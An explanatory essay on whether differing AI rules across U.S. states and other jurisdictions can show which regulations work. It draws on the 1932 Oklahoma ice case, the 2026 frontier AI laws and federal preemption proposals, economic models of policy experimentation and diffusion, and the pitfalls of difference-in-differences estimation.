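# What regulators can learn when different jurisdictions try different AI rules

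## How AI rules differ, and what could be learned from the differences

Some governments require the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models to publish safety plans. Others regulate the use of AI in decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, and some rely on voluntary agreements with developers. In the United States, where Congress has not passed a general AI statute, much of the binding law comes from the states.

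Some policy researchers think this variety is useful because each jurisdiction (a state, country or union of countries that makes its own rules) can see how the others' rules turn out. Kohler's *Technology Federalism* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described the American states as "laboratories of democracy" for AI. The comparison with a laboratory comes from a lawsuit about ice almost a century ago. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), used the same phrase and urged Congress to build on what the states had tried.

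### The Oklahoma ice case

In 1925 Oklahoma declared the making and selling of ice a "public business". Anyone who wanted to sell ice needed a licence from the state's Corporation Commission, and had to prove at a hearing that the area needed more ice. The commission could refuse if licensed sellers already met the need. Selling without a licence was a misdemeanor, punishable by a fine of up to $25 a day.

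A man named Liebmann began building an ice plant in Oklahoma City without applying for a licence. The New State Ice Company, which had a licence and had invested $500,000 in the city, sued to stop him. It lost in two lower courts and then, in March 1932, in the U.S. Supreme Court (*New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*). Justice George Sutherland wrote for the majority that selling ice was an ordinary private trade, like a grocer's or a shoemaker's, and that the licence rule tended to create monopolies. He added that a state could not save an unconstitutional restriction by calling it an experiment.

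Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, and Justice Harlan Stone joined him. Brandeis thought a legislature could reasonably treat ice as a public utility, but he did not claim that the wider idea behind the law would work. Some people blamed the Depression on unbridled competition and too many factories, and thought new plants in crowded industries should need a licence. "Whether that view is sound nobody knows," Brandeis wrote, and he listed serious objections to it. He wanted to address the uncertainty through trial and error, which had served the physical sciences well. A single state could "serve as a laboratory" and try out new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

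That last phrase holds only if the harm from a bad rule stays inside the state that adopts it. This was roughly true of ice. An ice plant supplied its own town and the places a truck could reach, so if licensing raised the price of ice in Oklahoma City, mostly people around Oklahoma City paid it.

The assumption fits AI much less well, because developers usually offer the same model everywhere. For this reason, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argued that California, New York and Illinois have together set "a de facto national compliance standard". If so, a mistake in the Illinois law could make models worse, or delay their release, for people in Texas. Weak rules can also harm people elsewhere. The Illinois law is about incidents, such as cyberattacks, that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property,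 and the victims could live anywhere.

A spillover is an effect that one jurisdiction's rule has in another. Spillovers weaken Brandeis's reassurance that a state can experiment without risk to the rest of the country, and they also undermine comparisons between jurisdictions. Suppose the Illinois law leads a developer to make its model safer, and the developer releases that model in all fifty states. Illinois and its neighbours will then look equally safe, and an observer who compares them will conclude that the law did nothing.

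### AI rules in December 2026

Several of the laws below apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Lawmakers usually define them by the computing power used to train them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do about them. New York's starting date comes from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), and Colorado's comes from the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

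| Jurisdiction and rule | Whom it binds | Main requirements | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Publish a safety framework; assess severe risks; report serious incidents | 1 January 2026 (signed September 2025) |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Much the same as California, with incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
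| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of frontier models, with most duties on those with revenue above $500 million | Much the same as California, plus a yearly audit by an independent outsider | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Developers and business users of software that influences decisions on jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care or public services | Tell people about the software; explain unfavourable decisions within 30 days; offer human review | 1 January 2027 |
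| European Union, AI Act (the part on general-purpose models) | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties where a model poses "systemic risk" | Document the model; for systemic-risk models, also assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025 (enacted June 2024) |
| United States, federal framework | Only companies that volunteer | Give the government access to models before release | June 2026 |

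The rules in these six rows vary less than the number of rows suggests. New York amended its act in 2026 to bring it into line with California's, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Illinois differs mainly in its audit requirement. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, described the requirement as a step from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification. California and New York require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. CSIS found that legislators in both states had considered making outside review compulsory but dropped the idea before the governors signed.

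The European rules differ more. They apply to smaller models and cover risks that the American laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Colorado's law regulates how employers and lenders use scores produced by software. Comparing it with California's law would not show which is better, because the two laws address different problems.

A study would be wrong to treat the United States as a place without AI rules. It is the lighter-touch country in this table because its national framework is voluntary, alongside agreements that let a federal centre test five large developers' models before release. But the four states in the rows above have AI rules of their own, and the federal government can also be heavy-handed. In June 2026 it used export controls to cut off non-citizens' access to two models from the developer Anthropic.

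As of December 2026, the duties in New York, Illinois and Colorado have not begun, so nobody can have measured their effects.

### Four things a regulator might learn

People who say the states will show which AI rules "work" can mean at least four things: that a rule reduces harm, that its costs are acceptable, that companies can obey it and officials can enforce it, or that it survives legal challenges and political opposition. Each claim needs different evidence, and a rule can work in one sense but not in another.

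Whether a rule reduces harm is usually what the public cares about, and it is the hardest of the four to find out. Colorado's law should mean that fewer people lose a job or a loan because of wrong data or an unchecked score. To check this, someone would have to know how many bad decisions there were and how many there would have been without the law, which counting the notices companies send out would not show. The problem is worse for the frontier laws because the disasters they are meant to prevent are rare. One would expect a year without a catastrophe in Illinois with or without the law.

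Some costs are easier to count, such as the hours that staff spend on paperwork and the auditor's fee. Others are hard to trace because they come from businesses or products that never existed. Sutherland objected that the Oklahoma law shut out new businesses, but there are no accounts to inspect for an ice plant that nobody built, or for an AI product that a company decided not to offer. Much of what politicians say about cost is also a forecast. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, warned that the original RAISE Act "would impose broad compliance obligations", no developer had yet had to comply with it.

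A regulator may need to watch only one jurisdiction to learn whether companies can obey a rule and officials can enforce it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when software "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result. Regulators elsewhere can watch whether employers are able to tell when software meets this test. The act also gives people a chance to have a human reconsider an unfavourable decision, where this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the software and must not simply default to its output. A year or two of practice should show whether the attorney general can distinguish a real review from a nominal one. Experience in Illinois should show whether there are enough auditors who understand frontier models and have no financial interest in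 the companies that build them. Other states could use that knowledge even if nobody measured the effect on harm.

Other states learned mainly the fourth kind of lesson from the Oklahoma ice law. After the law had been on the books for about seven years, they could firmly conclude only that the Supreme Court would not allow it. The decision did not settle whether licensing had given Oklahomans better or cheaper ice. Even the legal lesson became outdated. The Court never overruled the decision, but according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann*, later rulings that gave legislatures broad authority have effectively superseded it.

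AI laws face the same kind of test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that Colorado's legislature has already repealed its first AI law, and that a pending lawsuit by the developer xAI could delay the replacement. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has urged Congress to override state AI laws it considers too burdensome.

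CSIS's case for the states as test beds comes close to mistaking survival for success in the other three senses. Its main evidence is that the strictest bills failed while moderate ones became law, which is a finding about politics. California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, never took effect because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Its failure therefore doesn't show whether a shutdown duty would prevent harm, or what it would cost. CSIS also observed that the bills that passed mirror what the industry already does. This probably helped them pass and keeps compliance cheap, but it is also a reason to doubt that they change very much.

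### What would have happened anyway

Measuring a rule's effect means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the rule. The second outcome is called the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it. Suppose a town puts speed bumps on Mill Street after a year with nine crashes, and the next year there are four. The bumps prevented five crashes only if there would have been nine again without them. There might well have been six, since the town chose Mill Street after an unusually bad year and the next one would probably have been better anyway.

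A resident suggests comparing Mill Street with Oak Street, which has no bumps and had eight crashes in the second year. But the town also opened a bypass that year, which took most of the lorries off Mill Street, so the gap between the two streets reflects the bypass as well as the bumps. This problem is called confounding, and it occurs when an observer credits a rule with the effect of something else that differs between the places.

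Now suppose the town had planned speed bumps for twenty similar streets in alphabetical order, and the builder went bankrupt after the tenth. Which streets have bumps then has nothing to do with how people drive. Comparing the two groups is a natural experiment, in which events or laws, rather than a researcher, determine who gets the rule. The ten unfinished streets give a fair idea of what would have happened on the others without bumps. But if drivers avoid the bumps by turning into Oak Street, some crashes move there, and the comparison overstates how much the bumps help.

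The lawyers in the ice case ran into the first two problems. The ice company's lawyers told the Court that the industry had noticeably improved since 1925 and that the law deserved most of the credit. Liebmann's lawyers answered that the ice makers could have bought better machinery and improved their service without any law. In the Court's printed summaries of their arguments, neither side compared Oklahoma with a state that had no licences. Home ice-making was also an obvious confounder. Sutherland pointed out that people could by then buy an appliance to make ice in their kitchens, which might have pushed ice makers to improve in any state.

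Confounding is likely to be severe with AI. California is at the centre of AI development, so its adoption of SB 53 was not random, and it would differ from most other states even without the law. Comparing one place before and after a law is no more reliable, because AI models change so fast. In April 2026, three months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic restricted the release of a model that could reportedly find thousands of software flaws on its own. If serious incidents rise or fall in 2027, the change may be due more to new models than to new laws.

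A chance event like the builder's bankruptcy could still create a useful comparison. If a court delayed Colorado's law for a year, the new start date would depend on the progress of a lawsuit and probably not on how Colorado's employers and lenders were behaving. Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold is also somewhat arbitrary, so a researcher might compare developers just above it with those just below. But so few companies train frontier models that there may be none close to the threshold on either side.

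## Whether governments try new rules and copy the ones that work

Brandeis's laboratory is useful only if some state tries a new policy and other states notice how it turned out and act on it. Since 1980, economists have modelled how states decide whether to try new policies, and several of their models predict too few experiments or experiments of the wrong kind. Researchers who study how policies spread find that states copy one another a great deal, but since about 2000 American states have mostly copied states governed by the same party.

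### The temptation to wait

In *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980), the economist Susan Rose-Ackerman assumed that politicians want to stay in office. A governor whose new policy fails may lose the next election. If the policy succeeds, other governors can copy it at little risk. Many will therefore prefer to free-ride, which means waiting while another government bears the cost and risk of trying a policy, then copying it if it works.

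Colorado is already on its second AI law and faces a lawsuit over it. Legislators elsewhere can read both texts and follow the case without going through the same drafting and litigation themselves.

The model in Callander and Harstad's *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2013) makes the size of the problem easy to calculate. Suppose that a policy that works is worth 1 to a state. An experiment succeeds with probability p = 0.5 and has a downside of k = 0.3, which covers money, political risk and any other disadvantage compared with playing safe. A state on its own would experiment, because the expected gain of 0.5 is greater than the downside of 0.3.

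Suppose a second state, B, has the same needs as A. If A is already experimenting, a trial in B matters only when A's fails and B's succeeds, which has a probability of p(1−p) = 0.25. Both states could then use B's policy, so B's trial is worth 2p(1−p) = 0.5 to them together, which is more than its cost of 0.3. But B would bear the whole cost and receive a benefit of only 0.25, so B waits.

| What the states do | Expected gain to A | Expected gain to B | Total |
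|---|---|---|---|
| Neither experiments | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A experiments, B waits | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Both experiment | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

Each state would prefer that the other run the experiment. The resulting loss grows with the number of states that could learn from it. With fifty identical states, seven experiments would be worth running, because even a small chance that the seventh is the first to succeed would benefit all fifty. But once one state has experimented, each of the others waits, because its own expected benefit from a second experiment is 0.25 and the cost is 0.3.

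This arithmetic assumes that experiments succeed or fail independently. But if two states pass the same AI rule, it will probably work in both or in neither, so the second trial adds little. New York's amended act nearly repeats California's, although it will still show whether different officials can enforce such a law. The yearly audit in Illinois is a new experiment.

The other assumption is that everybody can see which experiments succeeded. The frontier laws address rare disasters, so nobody may ever see whether they worked. A state that waits for proof that California's law averted a disaster gains nothing from free-riding, and it still has no rule from California's experiment that it can confidently copy.

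### National and local experiments

Koleman Strumpf's *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (2002) found that having a national government run the experiments when states hold back need not lead to more innovation, even though it would count the benefits to everyone. As Callander and Harstad describe Strumpf's model, the central policymaker has to apply the same policy in every district, so trying a new rule exposes the whole country to it at once. With the numbers above, a policy that either succeeds in both states or fails in both would have a combined expected gain of 0.4, after subtracting 0.6 for trying it in both. Leaving the states alone yields 0.7, even though one of them free-rides.

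In Strumpf's model, local governments do best when they differ from one another. A state with unusual needs learns less from its neighbours and has more reason to run its own trial, so there can be a fair variety of experiments despite free-riding. Kollman, Miller and Page (2000) also favoured decentralisation. In their computer simulations, many units searching in parallel outperformed a central search on problems of moderate complexity.

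In *Political Decentralization and Policy Experimentation* (2009), Hongbin Cai and Daniel Treisman looked at elections and concluded that local governments usually experiment too little and a national government usually experiments too much. A candidate for national office needs only a majority, so they can propose trying a risky policy in a minority of districts, and voters everywhere else will get the information without the risk. Such a proposal can win even when it harms the test districts more than it benefits the rest.

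Which of these models fits depends on what the national government can do. Strumpf's policymaker resembles a Congress that passes one statute for the whole country. Cai and Treisman's candidate is more like China's central government, whose ministries often pick a few regions to test a policy.

### Policies that neighbours will not want to copy

Earlier models treated experimenting as a yes-or-no choice. Callander and Harstad let states choose what to try as well. Their model has three stages:

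1. Each of two states picks a policy, which is a point on a line. The line might run from light rules to strict ones.
2. Each state decides whether to pay for an experiment that could make its policy work well.
3. Both see the results, and each adopts one of the two policies, its own or its neighbour's.

A working policy is still worth 1, but a state also loses something if its policy is far from its ideal. Suppose the two states' ideals are 0.4 apart and the loss is the square of the distance. A state that copies its neighbour's policy then loses 0.16. If the neighbour is experimenting, waiting is worth 0.42 to a state and running its own trial as well is worth 0.41, so it narrowly prefers to wait. The two states' total gain is 0.62.

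Either state would be much better off if the other stopped waiting, and a small change in their policies can bring this about. Suppose each state moves its policy 0.05 further from the other's. Each loses only 0.0025 by leaving its own ideal, but the loss from copying rises to about 0.20. Waiting is now no better than experimenting, and any further move makes experimenting the better choice. Both states then experiment, and the total rises to about 0.80.

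The states would gain most here if each moved 0.1 towards the other, a quarter of the gap between their ideals, because whichever experiment succeeded would then suit both fairly well. The total would be 0.84. But copying would be so easy that each state would go back to waiting. To discourage free-riding, states left to themselves choose policies that are less useful to their neighbours and slightly worse for themselves.

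Callander and Harstad concluded that a decentralised system works best when its members differ somewhat, because the more alike states are, the more they are tempted to copy each other and the further apart they push their policies. They also criticised Brandeis directly, arguing that one state's experiment may not benefit the rest of the country even if it poses no risk to it.

The frontier AI laws show little sign that states are trying to deter copying. A state that wanted to do so might build its audits around an agency that no other state has. New York did nearly the opposite when it amended its act to match California's. A plausible reason is that lawmakers wanted to spare companies the cost of obeying several different laws. Callander and Harstad's basic model leaves out this benefit of matching, though they include it in an extension. For AI, the bigger threat to learning may be that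 states choose policies that are too similar.

### National rules before or after the trials

Callander and Harstad then added a central government that waits for the results and imposes one of the two policies on both states. This does harm once the experiments are over, because if both experiments succeeded, one state has to give up a policy that suited it for one that suits it less.

The benefit comes earlier, because the states know a single national policy is coming. A state whose experiment succeeds may see its policy adopted nationally, while one that doesn't experiment will probably have to adopt a neighbour's. Callander and Harstad call this competition a "policy tournament". It can make states more willing to experiment. It can also make their policies more similar, since a policy that suits only the state that devised it makes a poor national standard. Neither effect is certain,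 and whether central harmonisation is better overall depends on how much the states differ.

Congress would harmonise AI rules through preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. The tournament is a reason to favour preemption eventually, provided that states first have time to run their experiments and Congress then chooses rules based on the results. The main House proposal of 2026 met neither condition.

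In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy AI. According to a document from Trahan's office, the draft would displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on marking AI-generated content. It would also "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, though state attorneys general could still enforce the federal version.

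Of those three frontier laws, only California's had taken effect, five months earlier. If Congress had passed the draft that summer, the ban would have lasted into 2029, and Illinois could not have started the audits it requires from 2028 until the ban ended. But the draft also borrowed from the states, and its revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic risk closely resemble those in the Illinois law. The states influenced the draft by writing bills that legislators could agree on, before anyone knew how the laws would perform.

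The three-year limit also reverses the order in the model, because power would go to Congress first and then return to the states. This would be a weak national experiment, since every state would be under the same rule at the same time and nobody could compare states with and without it.

#### The arguments over preemption

Obernolte wanted "a clear federal framework that promotes innovation", and Trahan's office argued that the federal government could implement transparency, auditing and whistleblower rules better than the states. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), when the two introduced a narrower bill in July, their summary said that uniform national standards would avoid a patchwork of state rules. Supporters of federal rules can also point to spillovers. If developers already follow the strictest state's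 law everywhere, letting each state set its own rules produces little variety to learn from, and one state's legislature ends up making rules for people who cannot vote it out.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that critics of the June draft included industry, civil society and labour groups. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn what is now a minimum for state AI laws into "a federal ceiling". He argued that states have acted on technology while Congress has stalled, and that AI will produce harms that no federal statute written in 2026 anticipates. Another group, the Alliance for Secure AI, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it gave too little protection to justify overriding the states.

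The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, narrowed preemption and removed the time limit. It would bar states from placing new duties on developers over catastrophic risks from frontier models, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). The office described the ban as matching the tasks the federal government would take on. BillTrack50's *US HR9925* (2026) notes that states would keep their powers to protect consumers and minors.

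ARI objected that the ban on state laws would start immediately, while the private organisations meant to check developers' safety work would take years to set up. During those years, states would be unable to try new rules and the federal system would not yet be producing results. ARI also feared that loose drafting could extend the ban to state laws on AI products that harm patients and consumers. In September, a coalition that included ARI, Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate for binding federal minimum standards that states could exceed, in a letter published by ARI (2026).

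#### Where the federal bills stand

By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee in the House but none had reached the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Targeted News Service recorded that Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. Two other bills followed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the three would override stronger state laws, and called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

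| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Overrides laws on developing AI models for three years | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, first version (July 2026) | Bars new duties over catastrophic risk, with no end date | In committee since 23 July; Trahan has issued a revision |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (November 2026) | Leaves stronger state laws alone | Backed by Trahan; Obernolte has not formally joined |
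| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Leaves stronger state laws alone | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act (December 2026) | Leaves stronger state laws alone | Discussion draft with sponsors from both parties |

None of these had become law by 4 December 2026. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. So even if Congress acted early in 2027, the state laws would apply on their own for some time.

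A federal floor would leave states more room to experiment than the June draft would. Illinois could keep its audits, and another state could try something stricter. But no state could try regulating less than the federal minimum, which is what a critic of AI regulation would most like to test. A floor that began only after two or three years of state trials would come closest to what Callander and Harstad describe.

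### Which states follow which

A good experiment helps other governments only if they learn from it. Political scientists call the spread of a policy from one government to others "policy diffusion", and learning is only one of its causes. States also compete with their neighbours, follow their party, or face the same problem and arrive at the same answer independently. Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) argued that such independent adoption is often hard to distinguish from copying.

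*Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) tracks the adoption of 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020. Most come from an existing database of state laws on subjects such as education, guns, taxes and voting. To avoid missing important laws, DellaVigna and Kim also searched 11,316 economics working papers for state policies that economists had evaluated, which added 53. They recorded the year each of the 48 contiguous states adopted each policy, if it did, and estimated how the chance that a state adopts a policy depends on which states have already adopted it.

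From the 1950s to the 1990s, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy was whether nearby states had adopted it. This could reflect learning, since officials hear most about neighbouring states, but it could also reflect competition between neighbours or similar preferences. In the 2000s and 2010s, nearness mattered about as much as before, but party mattered far more. The best predictor became whether the state's governing party also controlled the states that already had the policy.

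Voters' views do not explain the influence of party control. DellaVigna and Kim added survey measures of opinion in each state to their analysis, along with migration between states as a rough measure of information flow. These accounted for nearly half of the apparent influence of geography and demographics but barely changed the influence of party control. The researchers also looked at states where one party went from sharing power to holding the governorship and both legislative chambers. In earlier decades, this change had no detectable effect on which laws passed. In the last two decades, it made states more likely to pass laws associated with the governing party but did not affect bipartisan laws.

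Health insurance for people on low incomes shows how poorly state policy can match local need. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 offered states money to extend Medicaid to adults earning up to 138% of the federal poverty line. The federal government paid the whole cost for new enrollees until 2016 and 90% after that. Republican-voting states joined late or not at all, even though a larger share of their residents would have benefited. The original Medicaid programme began in 1966 with a somewhat less generous subsidy, yet 26 states joined within a year and nearly all within four, and a state's politics did not predict when it joined.

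These patterns do not prove that states ignore results. For most of the 602 policies, DellaVigna and Kim could not observe whether the policy worked, and they describe their findings as patterns rather than causes. They did sort the policies from the economics papers into effective and ineffective, using the papers' own estimates. Party politics had become more important for the spread of both kinds, so even an effective policy no longer spreads as easily between states run by different parties as it would have in the 1970s.

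Their results also don't fit well with free-riding. If states were waiting to see how a policy turned out, adoption should be slow at first, and the early adopters should be states with enough resources to recover from a failure. DellaVigna and Kim found that states with more resources were no more likely to introduce new policies. They also found that policies have spread faster in the last two decades, especially policies that no more than 20 states adopted. Many legislatures now seem willing to pass a law before anyone could know whether it works elsewhere. In the models, states experiment to find a policy that works, but a politician who wants approval from party supporters has less reason to wait for results.

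### When success does persuade

Craig Volden's *States as Policy Laboratories* (2006) is probably the best evidence that states sometimes copy what works. Congress created the Children's Health Insurance Program in 1997 and let the states design their own versions. Volden compared every pair of states for each year from 1998 to 2001 and checked whether either had changed its programme to look more like the other's. States were more likely to imitate programmes that had raised the share of poor children with insurance.

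They were also more likely to imitate states that resembled them. Callander and Harstad see this as a limit on the laboratory idea, because a lesson that spreads only among similar states doesn't reach the others. Another limit is that children's health insurance was unusually easy to learn from. All the states were pursuing the same goal with federal money, and within a year or two official statistics showed how many poor children had insurance. There is no equivalent statistic for the frontier AI laws. Volden's study period also ends just as the partisan pattern in DellaVigna and Kim's data begins.

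Adoption records don't show what officials were thinking, so Daniel Butler, Volden and two colleagues ran experiments for *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* (2017). In national surveys, they gave American municipal officials short descriptions of another city's policy on zoning or home foreclosures, with details varied at random, and offered them more information. Officials whose ideology disposed them against a policy were less interested in learning about it. The gap shrank when the description stressed that the policy had succeeded, or that members of the official's own party had adopted it elsewhere. The experiments measured interest in learning about a policy rather than willingness to adopt it, but they suggest that partisanship reduces that interest without eliminating it.

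*How Research Affects Policy* (2021), by Jonas Hjort and colleagues, examined whether research findings change actual policy, using experiments across 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, mayors would pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, changed their beliefs when they saw the findings, and valued studies with larger samples more highly. In another, the researchers told a random selection of mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

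That is a large effect for a single briefing, but a reminder letter is cheap, brings in money and has no organised opponents. An AI audit requirement has well-funded opponents and no visible benefit in a normal year. More importantly, the Brazilian mayors received clear results from good studies. No one has done such a study of frontier model audits, so better communication would not help yet.

### Pilots that flatter the policy

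Copying a successful policy is only wise if the policy caused the success. In *Policy Experimentation in China* (2025), Shaoda Wang and David Yang examined 633 policy experiments that China's central government had run since 1980. The government used these trials in selected places to decide on national policy. This is close to the sequence Callander and Harstad favour, and it avoids the free-riding problem because the central government can assign the trials.

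More than 80% of the experiments took place in localities that were economically better off than average. Wang and Yang traced much of this to officials' career incentives. Local leaders also put extra resources into making the trials succeed, and the rest of the country could not match them when the policy became national. The central government did not fully allow for either problem when it judged the results, so some policies looked better in the trials than they could be elsewhere.

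AI rules may end up being tested in places where they are likely to work, even though American states choose their own experiments and nobody in Washington steers them. California has an unusual concentration of AI companies and of people who understand their products. Its attorney general might learn to spot a safety framework that lacks substance, but a state with only two technically trained lawyers working on AI may not be able to. If Congress made California's law national based on California's experience, it would risk the law not working as well elsewhere.

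### How AI laws have spread so far

New York amended its act and Illinois passed its own in the same year that California's took effect. Neither state could have been copying a proven success, because California's law had not had time to succeed or fail. Democrats controlled the governorship and both legislative chambers in all three states. Three states are a very small sample, but this pattern is what one would expect from DellaVigna and Kim's findings.

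Legislators may have had sensible reasons to move early. If they believe that a catastrophe is possible within a few years, waiting for evidence is risky, and copying a text that one governor has already scrutinized and accepted saves time. But when states adopt a law before there is evidence of its effects, the number of adoptions shows how popular it is with a certain kind of legislature rather than how well it works.

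Partisan adoption also makes the laws' effects harder to measure. When neighbouring states adopted policies together, researchers could compare them with similar states a little further away that had not. If nearly all the states with an AI law have Democratic governments and nearly all those without one have Republican governments, the two groups will also differ in their labour laws, consumer protection and courts, any of which could confound the comparison.

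## What a statistical comparison of jurisdictions can prove

Researchers can control for some of the differences between states by comparing changes instead of levels. California may always have more AI incidents than Ohio because it has more AI companies, but a constant gap doesn't affect a comparison of how much each state's figure changed.

The usual method is difference-in-differences, which takes the change in places that adopted a rule and subtracts the change over the same period in places that did not:

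effect = (after − before, adopters) − (after − before, others)

Suppose harm reports fall from 40 to 30 a year in states that adopt a rule, and from 38 to 34 in states that don't. The estimated effect of the rule is (30 − 40) − (34 − 38) = −10 + 4 = −6, or 6 fewer reports a year. This assumes that without the rule, reports in the adopting states would also have fallen by 4, from 40 to 36. Someone who looked only at the adopting states would credit the rule with the whole drop of 10, and someone who compared the two groups only in the second year would credit it with 4.

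The −6 is the effect on the states that adopted the rule, and other states might get a different result from the same text.

### Three assumptions behind the estimate

*Parallel trends* is the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. In the example, this means reports in the adopting states would also have fallen by 4. This could easily be wrong for AI. If businesses in those states were taking up AI faster than businesses elsewhere, reports there might have risen to 45 without the rule, and the rule's true effect would be −15. The comparison can also overstate the effect, because legislatures often act after an unusually bad year, as the town did with Mill Street. If reports would have dropped to 31 anyway, the rule prevented only one report.

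Researchers can't test this assumption directly, because it concerns something that didn't happen. Instead, they check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the rule. *Choosing an analytic approach* (Stone, Schuler and colleagues, 2025), a guide to evaluating state policies, describes such checks as only suggestive. They are even weaker for AI, because similar trends in two states when most people used AI as a chatbot are poor evidence about what happens once companies let it act on its own.

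The assumption also depends on whether changes are measured in absolute numbers or percentages. Suppose the comparison group is much larger and its reports fall from 400 to 360. Without the rule, the adopters' reports should have fallen from 40 to zero if both groups would have had the same numerical drop, or to 36 if both would have had the same percentage drop. A researcher has to choose between these assumptions before calculating the rule's effect.

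*No anticipation* means that the rule has no effect before it starts. Developers had about fourteen months to prepare between the enactment of the European Union's AI Act and the start of its duties for general-purpose models. Suppose early preparation in the example cut the adopters' reports in the "before" year from 46 to 40. The true effect is then −12, and the estimate misses half of it. Companies could also rush out risky products before a deadline, which would raise the "before" figure and make the rule look more effective than it is. An earlier baseline avoids both problems but gives other events more time to affect the comparison.

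*No spillovers* means that one state's rule doesn't change outcomes in another. If developers responded to the rule by making their models safer everywhere, the rule may have caused the fall from 38 to 34 in the other states. It would then have prevented 10 harms in the adopting states and 4 elsewhere, but the calculation subtracts the 4 from the 10. If companies instead moved risky products to states without the rule, reports there might otherwise have fallen to 30. The counterfactual for the adopting states would then be 32, and the rule's effect in the adopting states only −2.

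For frontier laws, the first kind of spillover is the greater worry, and it could bring the estimate to zero.

### Laws that start in different years

California's frontier AI law took effect in 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois begin to apply in 2027. Researchers call this pattern staggered adoption. It lets them study several changes instead of one, but they may be tempted to use early adopters as the comparison group for later ones.

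Suppose a rule prevents 5 incidents in its first year and 15 in its second, as officials learn to enforce it. State A adopts it in 2027, State B adopts it in 2028, and State C never does. Without the rule, each state would have 40 incidents every year.

| Incidents | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A (adopts in 2027) | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| State B (adopts in 2028) | 40 | 40 | 35 |
| State C (never adopts) | 40 | 40 | 40 |

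Comparing B with C from 2027 to 2028 gives the right answer for B's first year, (35 − 40) − (40 − 40) = −5. Comparing B with A gives (35 − 40) − (25 − 35) = +5, so a rule that reduced incidents in both states appears to have increased them. A's incidents were still falling because of the rule, but the calculation assumes that B's would have fallen by the same amount without it.

Economists call these "forbidden comparisons", as Austin, Karim and colleagues explain in *Which Policy Works, and Where?* (2026). For a long time, the standard regression, called two-way fixed effects, included them without making this obvious. It gives each state its own level and each year its own nationwide shift, then estimates a single effect for the rule. When states adopt the rule at different times, that estimate mixes sound comparisons with forbidden ones. *Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects* (2021)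 showed that the estimate can have the opposite sign to the true average effect, and can even fall outside the range of effects that the adopters experienced.

Newer methods compare each adopter only with states that never adopt the rule or have not yet adopted it. They use less of the data, so their estimates are less precise. *When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?* (2025) therefore defends the older regression for cases where the effect develops in the same way regardless of when a state adopts the rule. This condition seems unlikely to hold for AI laws, because later adopters can learn from the first states' experience of enforcement and AI models change from year to year.

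The newer methods also need some states to remain without the rule, so they could not evaluate a national minimum that took effect in every state at once.

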